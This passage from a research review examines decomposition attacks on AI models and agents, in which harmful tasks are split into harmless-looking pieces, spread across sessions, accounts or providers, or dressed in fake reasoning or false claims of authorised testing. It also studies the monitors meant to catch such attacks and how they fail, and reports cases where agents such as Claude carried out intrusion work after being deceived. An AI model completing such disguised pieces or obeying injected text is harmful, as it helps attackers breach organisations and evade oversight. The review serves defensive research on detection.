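They then tested whether safeguards could detect the attack. Llama Guard 3, a content classifier, had an AUC of only 0.60 when separating parts of refused questions from parts of acceptable ones. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

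They also built a stateful monitor, which stores up to 30 of a user's earlier requests, selecting those that looked most suspicious individually. A language model then judges them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful cases, between 13% and 19% of the monitor's flags were correct, even when only one in 4,000 of an attacker's requests was harmful. At that level, almost every flag from the single-request method was wrong. The monitor could help investigators decide whom to look at, but using its flags to ban users automatically would mostly ban innocent ones. It also relies on harmful parts looking somewhat more suspicious than ordinary requests, so it would have no basis for storing parts that looked the same as benign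 requests. It would not connect requests that an attacker had spread over several accounts either.

### Dividing the work of an agent

In these experiments, someone still had to combine the answers. With agents, the results can combine without a separate step, because each action changes the files, databases and accounts that the next one uses. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench to test this, with 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records.

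GPT-4o divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. An agent received either the whole task in one instruction or the subtasks one at a time. In the divided version, the researchers erased the conversation after every subtask, so only the changed state of the workplace connected the steps.

To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the researchers gave all 1,522 to three guard models, which are content classifiers for AI traffic, without showing them the neighbouring subtasks or the overall goal. The guard models labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks as benign. One person reviewed 150 of the subtasks and agreed with the guard models on 94.7% to 98.7% of them. Each task has several subtasks, so if 3% of subtasks were flagged at random, about one task in six would contain at least one flagged subtask.

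In the agents' refusal and completion rates, a divided task counts as refused if the agent refused any part of it, and as completed only if the agent made every required change.

| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
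| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the small models from the same companies, only partly because they refused more often. Across all seven agents, at least 68% of failures on divided tasks came from errors in carrying out the work, such as malformed commands, rather than from safeguards. Agents that make fewer errors would therefore complete more of the attacks.

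The drop in refusals cannot be attributed to division alone, because GPT-4o was instructed to conceal as well as divide. It kept sensitive details out of the requests and referred to them indirectly. A safeguard that looked up what a request referred to might find harmful content there, so this is partly a case of disguised text. Kothamasu and colleagues did not test division without concealment, so how much each contributed is unknown.

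### The 2025 espionage campaign and later cases

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion.

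The attackers deceived Claude by using software that split each intrusion into technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents without revealing the wider purpose. They also claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

Dividing the intrusions into small tasks hid what the tasks would add up to, and the false claim of authorised testing hid the lack of permission. Checking a company's network for weaknesses is routine work for a tester with the owner's permission, but it may be a crime without it. Many of the tasks were therefore impermissible even on their own, so the campaign only partly fits the formal definition. Division probably also made the claim more believable, since an agent that saw one small task could not see that its supposed clients were dozens of unrelated organisations.

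Anthropic describes the role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part. But it reports no attempts that used only one of the deceptions, so the relative importance of each deception is uncertain.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Investigators spent ten days mapping it and banned accounts as they identified them. The attackers were exposed by a pattern across many requests, which would have been weaker in a slower campaign.

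Attackers continued to divide tasks in 2026. In August, the security research group Cisco Talos published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of AI logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed. Some attackers had split risky work across sessions and files. One set of tools, called Hephaestus, used more than a dozen narrow agents, none of which had the full objective. Its operators broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. The researchers found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

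Most attackers in these logs simply claimed that they owned the equipment or had permission, and the model often accepted the claim. When one attacker's model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. The logs come only from attackers who carelessly exposed them, so they can't be used to estimate how common each method is.

Attackers have also combined models from different companies. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes an intrusion that exposed tax records, patient files and other public data. The attacker used Claude Code to break in and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the data taken, then used the analysis to direct new Claude sessions. The record contains 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Claude refused some requests at the start, so not every request appeared harmless. Still, the case shows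 how an attacker can split an operation between two companies, neither of which would see all of it in its own traffic.

### How much an attacker gains

One objection to these findings is that anyone who can divide a dangerous task well must already understand it and so needs little help. Jones and colleagues partly agree, because success with a combination of models proves nothing if the attacker can produce the harmful result alone. They therefore study attackers with fixed limits, such as an automated program that follows one strategy throughout.

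Their experiments and those of Brown and colleagues show that dividing a task can be easier than solving it. Qwen2.5-7B scored little better than guessing on the biology questions, but could divide them well enough to benefit from GPT-5's answers. The format made this easier, because the small model saw the answer options and could ask about each one. Someone planning a real project has no such list and may not know which steps are missing.

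The gain also depends on what the attacker already has. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with stronger models doing the dividing and combining:

| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 30% | 45% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5, while Llama 3.1 405B gained a great deal, partly because it refused some questions when working alone. An attacker could remove those refusals with modest further training. Anyone can download all four models, so a guarded model will add less as such models improve, unless guarded models improve just as fast.

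DecompBench similarly leaves open whether a much stronger downloadable model, such as GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, could complete the whole tasks without dividing them. Its weak, unguarded comparison model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, refused none of the whole tasks and completed none of them, which shows that they are hard for a small model.

The results for Qwen3-Coder-30B suggest that dividing the tasks did more than avoid refusals. The model completed 15.7% of the tasks when given them whole, or about 21% of those it did not refuse. If division had only prevented refusals, and the refused tasks were no harder than the rest, its success rate should have risen to about 20%, but it rose to 32.0%. Some of the improvement probably came from GPT-4o's planning, which turned one hard task into several easier ones. An attacker without such a planner would have to do that planning themselves.

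Evidence from real attacks partly supports the objection. Cisco Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined the results. Novices could produce working malicious tools but had trouble improving them, while experts built far more capable systems.

But a model can do work for experts who don't need its knowledge. The group behind the 2025 campaign probably knew how to break into a company's network, and Claude let a few people attempt it against about 30 organisations. Multiple-choice tests do not measure this kind of uplift. The most direct test of the objection would compare people who had a model's help on divided tasks with similar people who worked without it, and none of these experiments did that.

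## Monitoring requests together across accounts

To catch a decomposition attack, a service has to judge requests together, so it must first decide which requests belong together. In the robot example, the questions about batteries, motors and sensors might arrive in one conversation, from three accounts, or in a stream of requests with no account data. Researchers have built a monitor for each situation.

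### A running judgement over one conversation

Attacks are easiest to monitor when they stay in one conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* introduces DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models. Each task has a version divided into harmless-looking steps. Without a monitor, these divided versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

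The monitor is a small language model that judges the first request in a conversation alone, then the first two together, and so on. The paper calls this defence "surprisingly easy". With a carefully written prompt, it reached a defence success rate of 93%, better than the content classifier Llama Guard 4 and the larger model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also held up against automated attempts to defeat it.

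Detecting an attack spread across requests in a single conversation is easy largely because the conversation already shows which requests belong together. The monitor starts each new conversation with an empty history, so this result doesn't carry over to an attack spread across sessions or accounts.

### Clustering weak signals across accounts

Brown, who led the work on Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, later studied attacks that use many accounts in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The team first built such an attack to test against. One model holds the whole task and gives narrow pieces of it to agents under separate accounts, so no single agent's record reveals the goal. On ten hard hacking exercises, the downloadable model gpt-oss-120b solved none alone but 37% to 40% when it delegated work to GPT-5.2. The stronger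 GLM-5 already solved 90% alone, so delegating could add little.

At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor, which reads one agent's record at a time, caught nearly every attack confined to a single conversation but only about 20% of distributed attacks.

The stateful monitor starts with the standard monitor's score of how suspicious each request is, from 0 to 1. Another model then turns the request and its conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which contain conversations from all accounts, and adds the conversation to the nearest cluster or starts a new one if none is close enough. It keeps a list of the most suspicious conversations in each cluster.

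Most requests get no further review. A language model reads a cluster's most suspicious members together only if the new request is fairly suspicious or the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set threshold. Several weak signals can therefore trigger a review that none would trigger alone. The system adds negligible delay to about 99% of traffic because it compares each request with a limited number of clusters instead of every earlier conversation.

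Brown and colleagues hid the attacks in ordinary records of coding agents and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and they measured false positives as the share of harmless conversations that contained a refusal.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
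| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. In the figures above, both monitors catch fewer attacks when harmless conversations are more common, but the false-positive rate is also lower there, so the figures don't directly show the narrowing. To catch 85% of attacks at the higher traffic level, the stateful monitor needed a false-positive rate of 4.30%, and the standard one needed 9.01%.

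Even the lower rates would be a burden on a real service. One test stream at the higher level had 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, so a 1.47% rate would mean refusals in about 400 harmless conversations. A large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its workings. They found that an attack could be split across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous cases could stay in a cluster's memory and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar attempts under different accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on the pieces of an attack leaving enough related evidence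 to form a cluster.

### Retrieving similar requests without account data

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a service sees only the text of each request, with all users' requests mixed together. An ordinary embedding does little to link related requests in this setting, because a question about motors doesn't closely resemble one about batteries, even if both are for building the same robot.

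The researchers therefore trained an encoder, a small model that produces embeddings, to place pieces of the same harmful task near each other. The full harmful task acts as an anchor, and training pulls each piece towards it and so towards the other pieces. Training also pushes the harmful groups away from harmless requests, but it doesn't pull the harmless requests together. When the researchers trained a version that did, its accuracy fell sharply.

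TwinGate checks each new request in two stages. An ordinary encoder looks for a near-duplicate among earlier requests, and if it finds one, the system repeats the earlier verdict. This keeps common harmless questions from looking like a coordinated campaign. Otherwise, the trained encoder finds the most similar earlier request, and the system blocks the new one if the two are close enough. The first piece of an attack normally gets through because there is nothing for it to match.

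The researchers built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, including pieces of about 8,700 harmful tasks, and tested TwinGate on tasks it had not seen in training. It blocked at least one piece in more than 76% of attacks, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so an attacker typically already had one or two answers. In a simulation of live attacks, TwinGate cut the success rate from 99% to 9%. The rate was at most 18% when the attacker knew exactly how the system worked.

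Sun and colleagues also ran a sequential monitor of the DecomposedHarm type on the mixed traffic, and it blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. This is a poor test of the original design, because the monitor was reading requests from unrelated users as if they were one conversation.

TwinGate's memory limits how slowly an attack can proceed and still be caught. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held about six million requests. At 1,000 requests a second, the rate in the researchers' storage test, that memory would fill in 100 minutes. When TwinGate merged similar entries, it worked almost as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, which would extend the 100 minutes to just under seven hours. A service could add more storage, but it would then keep traces of its users' requests for longer, which the researchers regard as a privacy problem.

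### Linked requests and pooled answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by TwinGate's lead author, studies what no monitor of this kind can do. It distinguishes a linkable group from an access coalition. A linkable group is a set of requests that appear to come from one user, based on accounts, timing and other data the service has. An access coalition is a party that receives a set of answers and can combine them. The two can differ, since one person may control several accounts that the service can't connect, and several people who never compare answers may share one account.

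Suppose three accounts ask about batteries, motors and sensors. In one case, a single person owns all three accounts and combines the answers into the forbidden robot. In another, the accounts belong to three hobbyists who never meet. The wording, accounts, order and timing of the requests are identical in both cases, so a monitor receives the same input and must act the same way. Allowing all three requests lets the robot builder succeed in the first case, while blocking one refuses an innocent hobbyist in the second.

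When harmless and harmful uses produce identical requests, further analysis of those requests can't distinguish them. The model's draft answers, its internal activity and any classifier score would also be identical, because they all derive from the same input. The service needs separate evidence, such as a verified identity or a trustworthy record of what happened to the answers.

Sun and colleagues then calculated how many harmless requests a service must refuse in order to stop such attacks. They assumed that the defender has the full history of requests, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each request contributes to a harmful task. They also assumed that the attacker tries each piece once, and that the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for the same help.

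For example, suppose the attacker's battery question matches those of 20 hobbyists, the motor question those of 12, and the sensor question those of 30. Withholding any one answer stops the attack, so the service should block the motor question, which the fewest hobbyists asked. To be certain of stopping the attack, it must block all 13 motor questions, including the 12 from hobbyists. If it instead blocks all 13 with probability one half, it stops half of the attacks and refuses six hobbyists on average.

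With several harmful tasks, the service makes the same choice for each. Let D be the sum, over all tasks, of the number of matched benign requests for the piece that has the fewest. Let B be the expected number of matched benign requests that the service blocks during one attack campaign. Then the lowest attack success rate (ASR) that any defender can guarantee across all the tasks is

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D).

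In the robot example, D is 12 and B is 6, which gives a success rate of 50%. Sun and colleagues also built a dataset of 91 harmful programming tasks with 11,393 matched benign requests, for which D is 1,998. If the service may deny 1% of the matched benign requests, B is about 114. The attacker's success rate on the worst task is then 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94.3%. Reducing that rate to zero would require blocking 1,998 of the matched benign requests, or about 17.5% of them.

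The formula assumes that each piece belongs to only one task. If tasks share pieces, one block can disrupt several tasks, so fewer blocks are needed. When the researchers made 80% of the pieces shared, the block rate needed to stop every task fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

These percentages also refer only to matched benign requests, which may be a small part of a service's traffic. If they make up one request in 1,000, blocking 17.5% of them affects less than 0.02% of all requests. Sun and colleagues warn that measuring refusals as a share of all requests can understate a defence's burden on legitimate users. The refusals would affect the people who most often need the same help as attackers, such as security staff.

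The service faces a much better trade-off when harmless users form recognisable groups. If the hobbyists keep using the same established accounts and the attacker arrives on a new one, the service can block the newcomer and serve everyone else. In the dataset, this reduced the share of matched benign requests refused in order to stop every attack from 17.5% to 0.8%. The advantage disappears if harmless users also arrive on new accounts, and it shrinks if people can retry. To withhold a piece, the service must refuse every attempt to get it, including repeated attempts by harmless newcomers, so each attack it stops uses more of its refusal budget. With a budget of 1%, the attacker's success rate in this favourable case rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. The attacker also learns something from each decision about what gets through, while the service never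 learns whether it refused the right person.

Part of the damage from retries comes from how the service counts its mistakes. If it counts each refused user once, however often they try again, the number of attempts no longer enters the formula, but attackers can still learn from the service's decisions. In simulations, attackers who did so had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for those who stuck to one approach.

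### A test of ten policies

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on their dataset. One applied no defence, and eight were monitors that a service could run, including adaptations of the three designs described above. The tenth had an exact map from each request to the piece it supplies, which no real service would have. An acceptable policy could block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

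The researchers set the thresholds on one group of tasks and tested the policies on others, some similar to those used to develop the defences and some from new families. The attacker had one attempt at each piece. Every policy stayed within the 0.5% limit, so the table gives only attack success and the share of matched benign requests blocked.

| Policy | Similar tasks: attack success | Similar tasks: benign blocked | New tasks: attack success | New tasks: benign blocked |
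|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a content classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running judgement | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
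| Judge with a summary of what each request provides | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact map, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy within the limits stopped a useful share of attacks. On similar tasks, the best of these policies, the running judgement, still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On new tasks, the same monitor stopped nearly all attacks, but only by blocking almost two-thirds of the matched benign requests. In a related test on new tasks with many matched benign requests, every policy within the limits let all attacks succeed once the attacker had a second attempt.

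The test is weak evidence against the particular monitors. Four of them used a judge with only two billion parameters, and several never blocked anything at their chosen thresholds. The adapted version of TwinGate processed less than 5% of a typical attack request because its input was limited to 64 tokens. A repaired version processed more and recognised relevant requests better, but still blocked nothing within the limits. All the tasks were also artificial programming exercises.

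The results for the exact map are more informative, because that policy makes no mistakes about what a request provides. With one record for all users, it stopped every attack, but it also treated unrelated people as a single attacker and so blocked 22.3% of matched benign requests on the similar tasks. With a separate record for each linkable group, it blocked none of those benign requests, but attackers with new accounts always succeeded. A hypothetical policy that also knew who was pooling the answers would stop every attack with no false refusals.

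The real monitors often recognised the relevant requests too. Five of eight scoring methods separated them from unrelated traffic with an AUC of 0.969 to 0.989. But the AUC for separating the original attack requests from matched benign ones was between 0.49 and 0.54, close to guessing, once the researchers removed a standard opening that appeared only in the benign requests and had made them identifiable. The two sets were similar partly by design, because language models had written the benign requests to ask for the same help.

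### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies make different assumptions about what connects an attacker's requests. DecomposedHarm puts them in one conversation. Brown and colleagues spread them over accounts but expect them to be similar enough to cluster. TwinGate relies on a trained encoder to recognise pieces of the same task. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker can avoid leaving any such connection, which is the worst case for a defender. Real attackers may be less careful, since the people who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor left similar traces across accounts even though they knew how it worked.

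Test results depend just as much on the harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues used general coding and web tasks, and the TwinGate researchers used collections of everyday instructions. A monitor can do well on such traffic by recognising unusual subjects, because few harmless users in the test ask for the same help as the attacker. Neither group measured how often its monitor would refuse a security professional who needs exactly what the attacker needs. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the instructions for their cross-account judge that its policy can block legitimate defensive work.

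Sun and colleagues filled their test with matched benign requests. When they reduced these to one for each attack request, the running judgement lowered attack success on new tasks to 39.8% with one attempt, but attack success rose to 84.2% with five attempts. Stateful monitoring therefore looks most promising for specialised help that few harmless people request, and least promising for ordinary programming. Public data can't show where most real attacks fall in this range, because it doesn't reveal who pools answers.

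### The distillation campaigns

A dispute over distillation shows how much a provider can learn from a pattern of requests when it does have account data. Distillation means training one model on another's output, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude in breach of its terms of service.

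Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was about 670 per account, which a busy developer might also reach.

Anthropic's example of a typical request is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Nothing in that content would justify a classifier blocking it. Variations of such a request arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, and this pattern indicated a campaign. A decomposition attack with five requests would not produce a comparable volume.

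Anthropic identified the companies using evidence other than the wording of the requests, including network addresses, request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker can avoid such links. But the links did not always separate one party from another. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and carried unrelated customers' requests alongside the distillation traffic. A service that treated the network as one user would have mistaken those customers for part of the campaign.

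The harm is also more contested than in an attack on a computer network. Anthropic argues that distilled models may lack safeguards against misuse, but it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. Its post describes the evidence but omits the underlying metadata, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

None of the three companies had replied publicly or answered press enquiries when TechInformed reported the accusations. China's Ministry of Commerce later rejected related US accusations that Moonshot had used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model, released in July, and called the practice widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*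 that researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims about Kimi K3.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusations against all three companies and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), describes traffic spread over several providers and resellers, so each provider sees only part of the pattern. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use.

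The activity continued after Anthropic detected it, by the company's own account. Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly three million exchanges a day.

### Identity checks, account costs and vetted access

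Sun and colleagues suggest several ways around their result, all of which add information or restrict what people can obtain. Verified identities would let a service connect all of one person's accounts and judge the requests together, much as the DecomposedHarm monitor does within a conversation. Verified identities would not reveal that two people were cooperating, or that someone was getting half of the answers from another company.

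Identity checks also shut out people who lack accepted documents or can't safely give their names. The checks leave the provider with a record linking real people to their questions about health, legal troubles or politics, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce that risk by proving that an account belongs to a distinct person without revealing the person's name, but issuers would still have to stop one person from collecting several.

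A service could instead require a fee, a deposit or a waiting period for each new account. This would limit retries and make it harder for someone to keep returning under new accounts. But a fee works better against large campaigns than small ones. At $20 per account, 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000, while the five needed for a small decomposition attack would cost $100. A fee high enough to deter the small attacker would also exclude many students and people in poorer countries, and a well-funded company might pay the $480,000 anyway.

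With vetted access, a service gives certain kinds of help only to users whose role it has checked. If it can withhold a necessary piece from everyone else, it doesn't need to find out who is pooling answers. Hospital security staff, for example, could keep access to help that the service refuses to strangers. The approach suits narrow fields better than general programming, where too many people would need approval. It also favours established institutions over independent researchers, and an approved user can still misuse the access or lose control of the account.

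Special access programmes can attract fraud. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and startups. It tightened verification on all three, so honest applicants now face more checks. Anthropic also began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing them can reveal a campaign spread over several services, but more organisations may then hold data about a user's activity.

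## How models mistake tool output for instructions

By checking identity, a provider can learn who opened an account, but not who wrote the web pages and emails that the account's agent reads. If a finance manager asks for a summary of an email in which a stranger has written an instruction to forward the figures, the model receives both the request and the instruction in the same stream. Developers try to protect the model by training it to weigh the two texts differently according to their role labels.

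### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's ranking of roles goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), in which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues compared the language models of the time to an operating system that gives every program full control of the machine. A line in a search result could override the developer's instructions because models often gave both the same priority. The paper proposed ranking system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own output and finally tool output.

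A model should still follow some instructions in low-ranking text. Wallace and colleagues distinguish aligned instructions, which share the goals of higher-ranking ones, from misaligned instructions, which conflict with those goals or are unrelated to them. If a developer sets up a model to sell cars, it should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not sell a car for a dollar or explain the equations of fluid flow. The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it can, and refuse only when it cannot proceed otherwise.

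The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of artificial examples. For aligned instructions, they split a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different roles. The model learned to respond as if the whole request had come from the role with the highest priority. For misaligned instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen them.

To create examples for web browsing, the researchers trained a second model to insert misleading instructions into search results. They accept that "click here" on a web page can be aligned with what the user wants, but they applied a stricter rule in training: the main model could use tool output as information but had to ignore every instruction it found while browsing. This rule is easy to train, but it prevents an agent from following an installation guide when a user asks it to, and the researchers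 listed it among the things to refine.

The new model was up to 63% more robust in the main tests than a version trained the same way without these examples. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks the researchers had left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in a system message was far less effective than training. The model refused more harmless requests in two tests, both built from requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

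Training for other purposes can also reinforce the hierarchy of roles. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that responses in ordinary training data almost always follow the system message. Just by learning the statistical patterns in this data, a model learns to give some roles more authority than others.

### Why a label is only more text

A processor can stop an ordinary program from running privileged commands, but a language model has no comparable mechanism for enforcing role labels. These labels began as a writing convention. Ye and colleagues recount that early models simply continued the text, so they might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?" People got better answers by writing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. Developers later replaced these words with reserved markers that the application inserts.

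Reserved markers make it harder for outsiders to write a genuine label. But the model still receives them as tokens, and their effect depends on what it learned about them in training. They also help only if the surrounding software applies them correctly. *When Context Gets Root* calls correct labelling a security requirement, particularly for memory and skill files, because text under a privileged label has more influence on the model.

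In training, text under the user label usually reads like something a user would write, and text under the tool label usually reads like data. Even if every label is correct, a model can therefore reduce its training errors by relying on the label, the style or some mixture of the two. A model that relies on style may mistake text in a web page for an instruction if it sounds like a user's request.

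### Measuring role confusion

Ye and colleagues built role probes to find out which of these signals models use. Like Schwarz's probes, a role probe works from a model's internal activity, but it estimates which role each token belongs to. If hₜ is the internal activity at token t, the token's score for role r is

score(r, t) = P(r | hₜ).

The researchers trained the probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text, each placed under five different labels: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning. Because the words were identical under all five, the probe could learn only how the label changed the model's internal activity. A probe trained on ordinary conversations would have the same ambiguity as the model, because label and style go together in them.

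The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes in which gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, had reasoned before answering. The reasoning passages had an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct labels and 83% with all labels removed. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning score was still 85%, and the user score for the same passages was only 2%. Although the probe had learned nothing about style, it responded to style because the model represented text labelled as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning in much the same way.

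Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models, since one conversation about tomatoes would be weak evidence. This time they put text written by users under a tool label, as happens in a prompt injection.

| Model | User score with user label | User score with tool label | Tool score with tool label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
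| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The false label lowered the user scores in the third column by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the models relied only on the label, those scores would be near zero.

System messages have a different weakness. In gpt-oss-20b, the system score depended mostly on how early a token appeared. Unlabelled text at the very start scored close to 100%, while a correctly labelled system message placed 100 tokens later scored about 5%. Ye and colleagues collected 160 prompts in which the system and user messages conflicted. The ratio of the system score to the user score predicted, with an AUC of 0.74, which instruction the model would follow. A prediction based on length had an AUC of 0.59.

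### From confusion to obedience

To test whether role confusion matters for safety, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning, which models normally act on without questioning where it came from. They added this fake reasoning to 313 harmful requests and sent them to six OpenAI models. The models complied with at most 4% of the original requests. When the fake reasoning was added, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with between 17% and 52%.

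Those requests were harmful in themselves, so a good content classifier could still have caught them. In a second experiment, the harm depended more on where the text appeared. An agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a private file to an outside server. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against the other models. Adding imitated reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

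The researchers then had a language model rewrite the imitations used with the harmful requests, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style. Against gpt-oss-20b, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Partial rewrites produced rates in between, and versions with lower reasoning scores never succeeded more often than those with higher ones.

A further experiment used 1,000 attacks on an agent running gpt-oss-20b. Every attack contained the same command, but the researchers varied the words and formatting around it, some of which presented the command as coming from the user. They measured the user score of the command alone. The success rate was 2% in the group of attacks with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

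Some framings might have been more effective for reasons unrelated to confusion, so Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that also accounted for the role each framing claimed. The coefficient on the user score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 6.01. An increase of 0.1 in the score went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high (e^0.601). The claimed role still made a difference at a given score, so the probe misses part of what leads the agent to obey.

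### Cause and correlation

The rewriting experiment is the best evidence that wording affects success, because the researchers changed the text and observed the result. The language model that did the rewriting may have changed more than style, for example by making the text less persuasive. But a loss of persuasiveness is unlikely to explain much of the drop, since in another test absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%).

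The evidence is weaker for the claim that role confusion inside the model causes attacks to succeed. In both sets of experiments, the researchers changed the text, which changed both the internal score and the agent's behaviour. The score predicts behaviour well, but some other effect of the wording could cause both. A more direct test would alter the model's internal activity without changing the text and check whether obedience changed.

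The results for gpt-oss-120b also suggest that mistaking tool output for a user's text isn't enough to make a model obey it. User-style text under a tool label had a user score of 85% in that model, yet it followed at most 2% of ordinary injected instructions. The two tests used different texts, so the comparison is rough. Ye and colleagues would explain the gap by memorisation, meaning that the model has learned to recognise familiar attacks, such as requests to upload private files, but doesn't reliably recognise where the text came from.

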